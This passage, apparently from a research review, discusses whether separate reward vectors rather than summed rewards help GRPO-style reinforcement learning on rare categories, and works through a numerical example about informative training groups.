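None of these studies compares a summed reward with a reward vector on uncommon categories while keeping the training data fixed. BD-GRPO and DISCO change how prompts are sampled or weighted, and each uses a single correctness reward in its main experiments. *Think Natively* combines several reward components into one number. EvoPref uses several scores, but its prompt clusters are not necessarily uncommon.

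In the closest experiment, Zhou, Chen and colleagues added a second reward to BD-GRPO, a language model's score for how faithfully the reasoning followed the document. They normalised this score separately from the correctness reward, as GDPO does. The extra reward improved the judged quality of the explanations but did not clearly improve macro-F1. They didn't compare this method with summing the two rewards before normalising, and the extra reward wasn't specific to the smaller classes.

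There is little theoretical reason to expect a reward vector to fix the frequency problem by itself, because a category that makes up 1% of the prompts also makes up 1% of the groups, regardless of how they are scored.

Extra reward components could help indirectly by making more groups informative. Suppose rollouts in the rare category give a fully correct answer 5% of the time but complete a useful intermediate step 30% of the time. A reward for the intermediate step alone would make 94% of groups informative instead of 34%, raising the rare category's contribution from 0.43 to about 1.2 informative groups per training step. A summed reward that included the intermediate step would help about as much, so this supports more detailed scoring, but not specifically separate scores.
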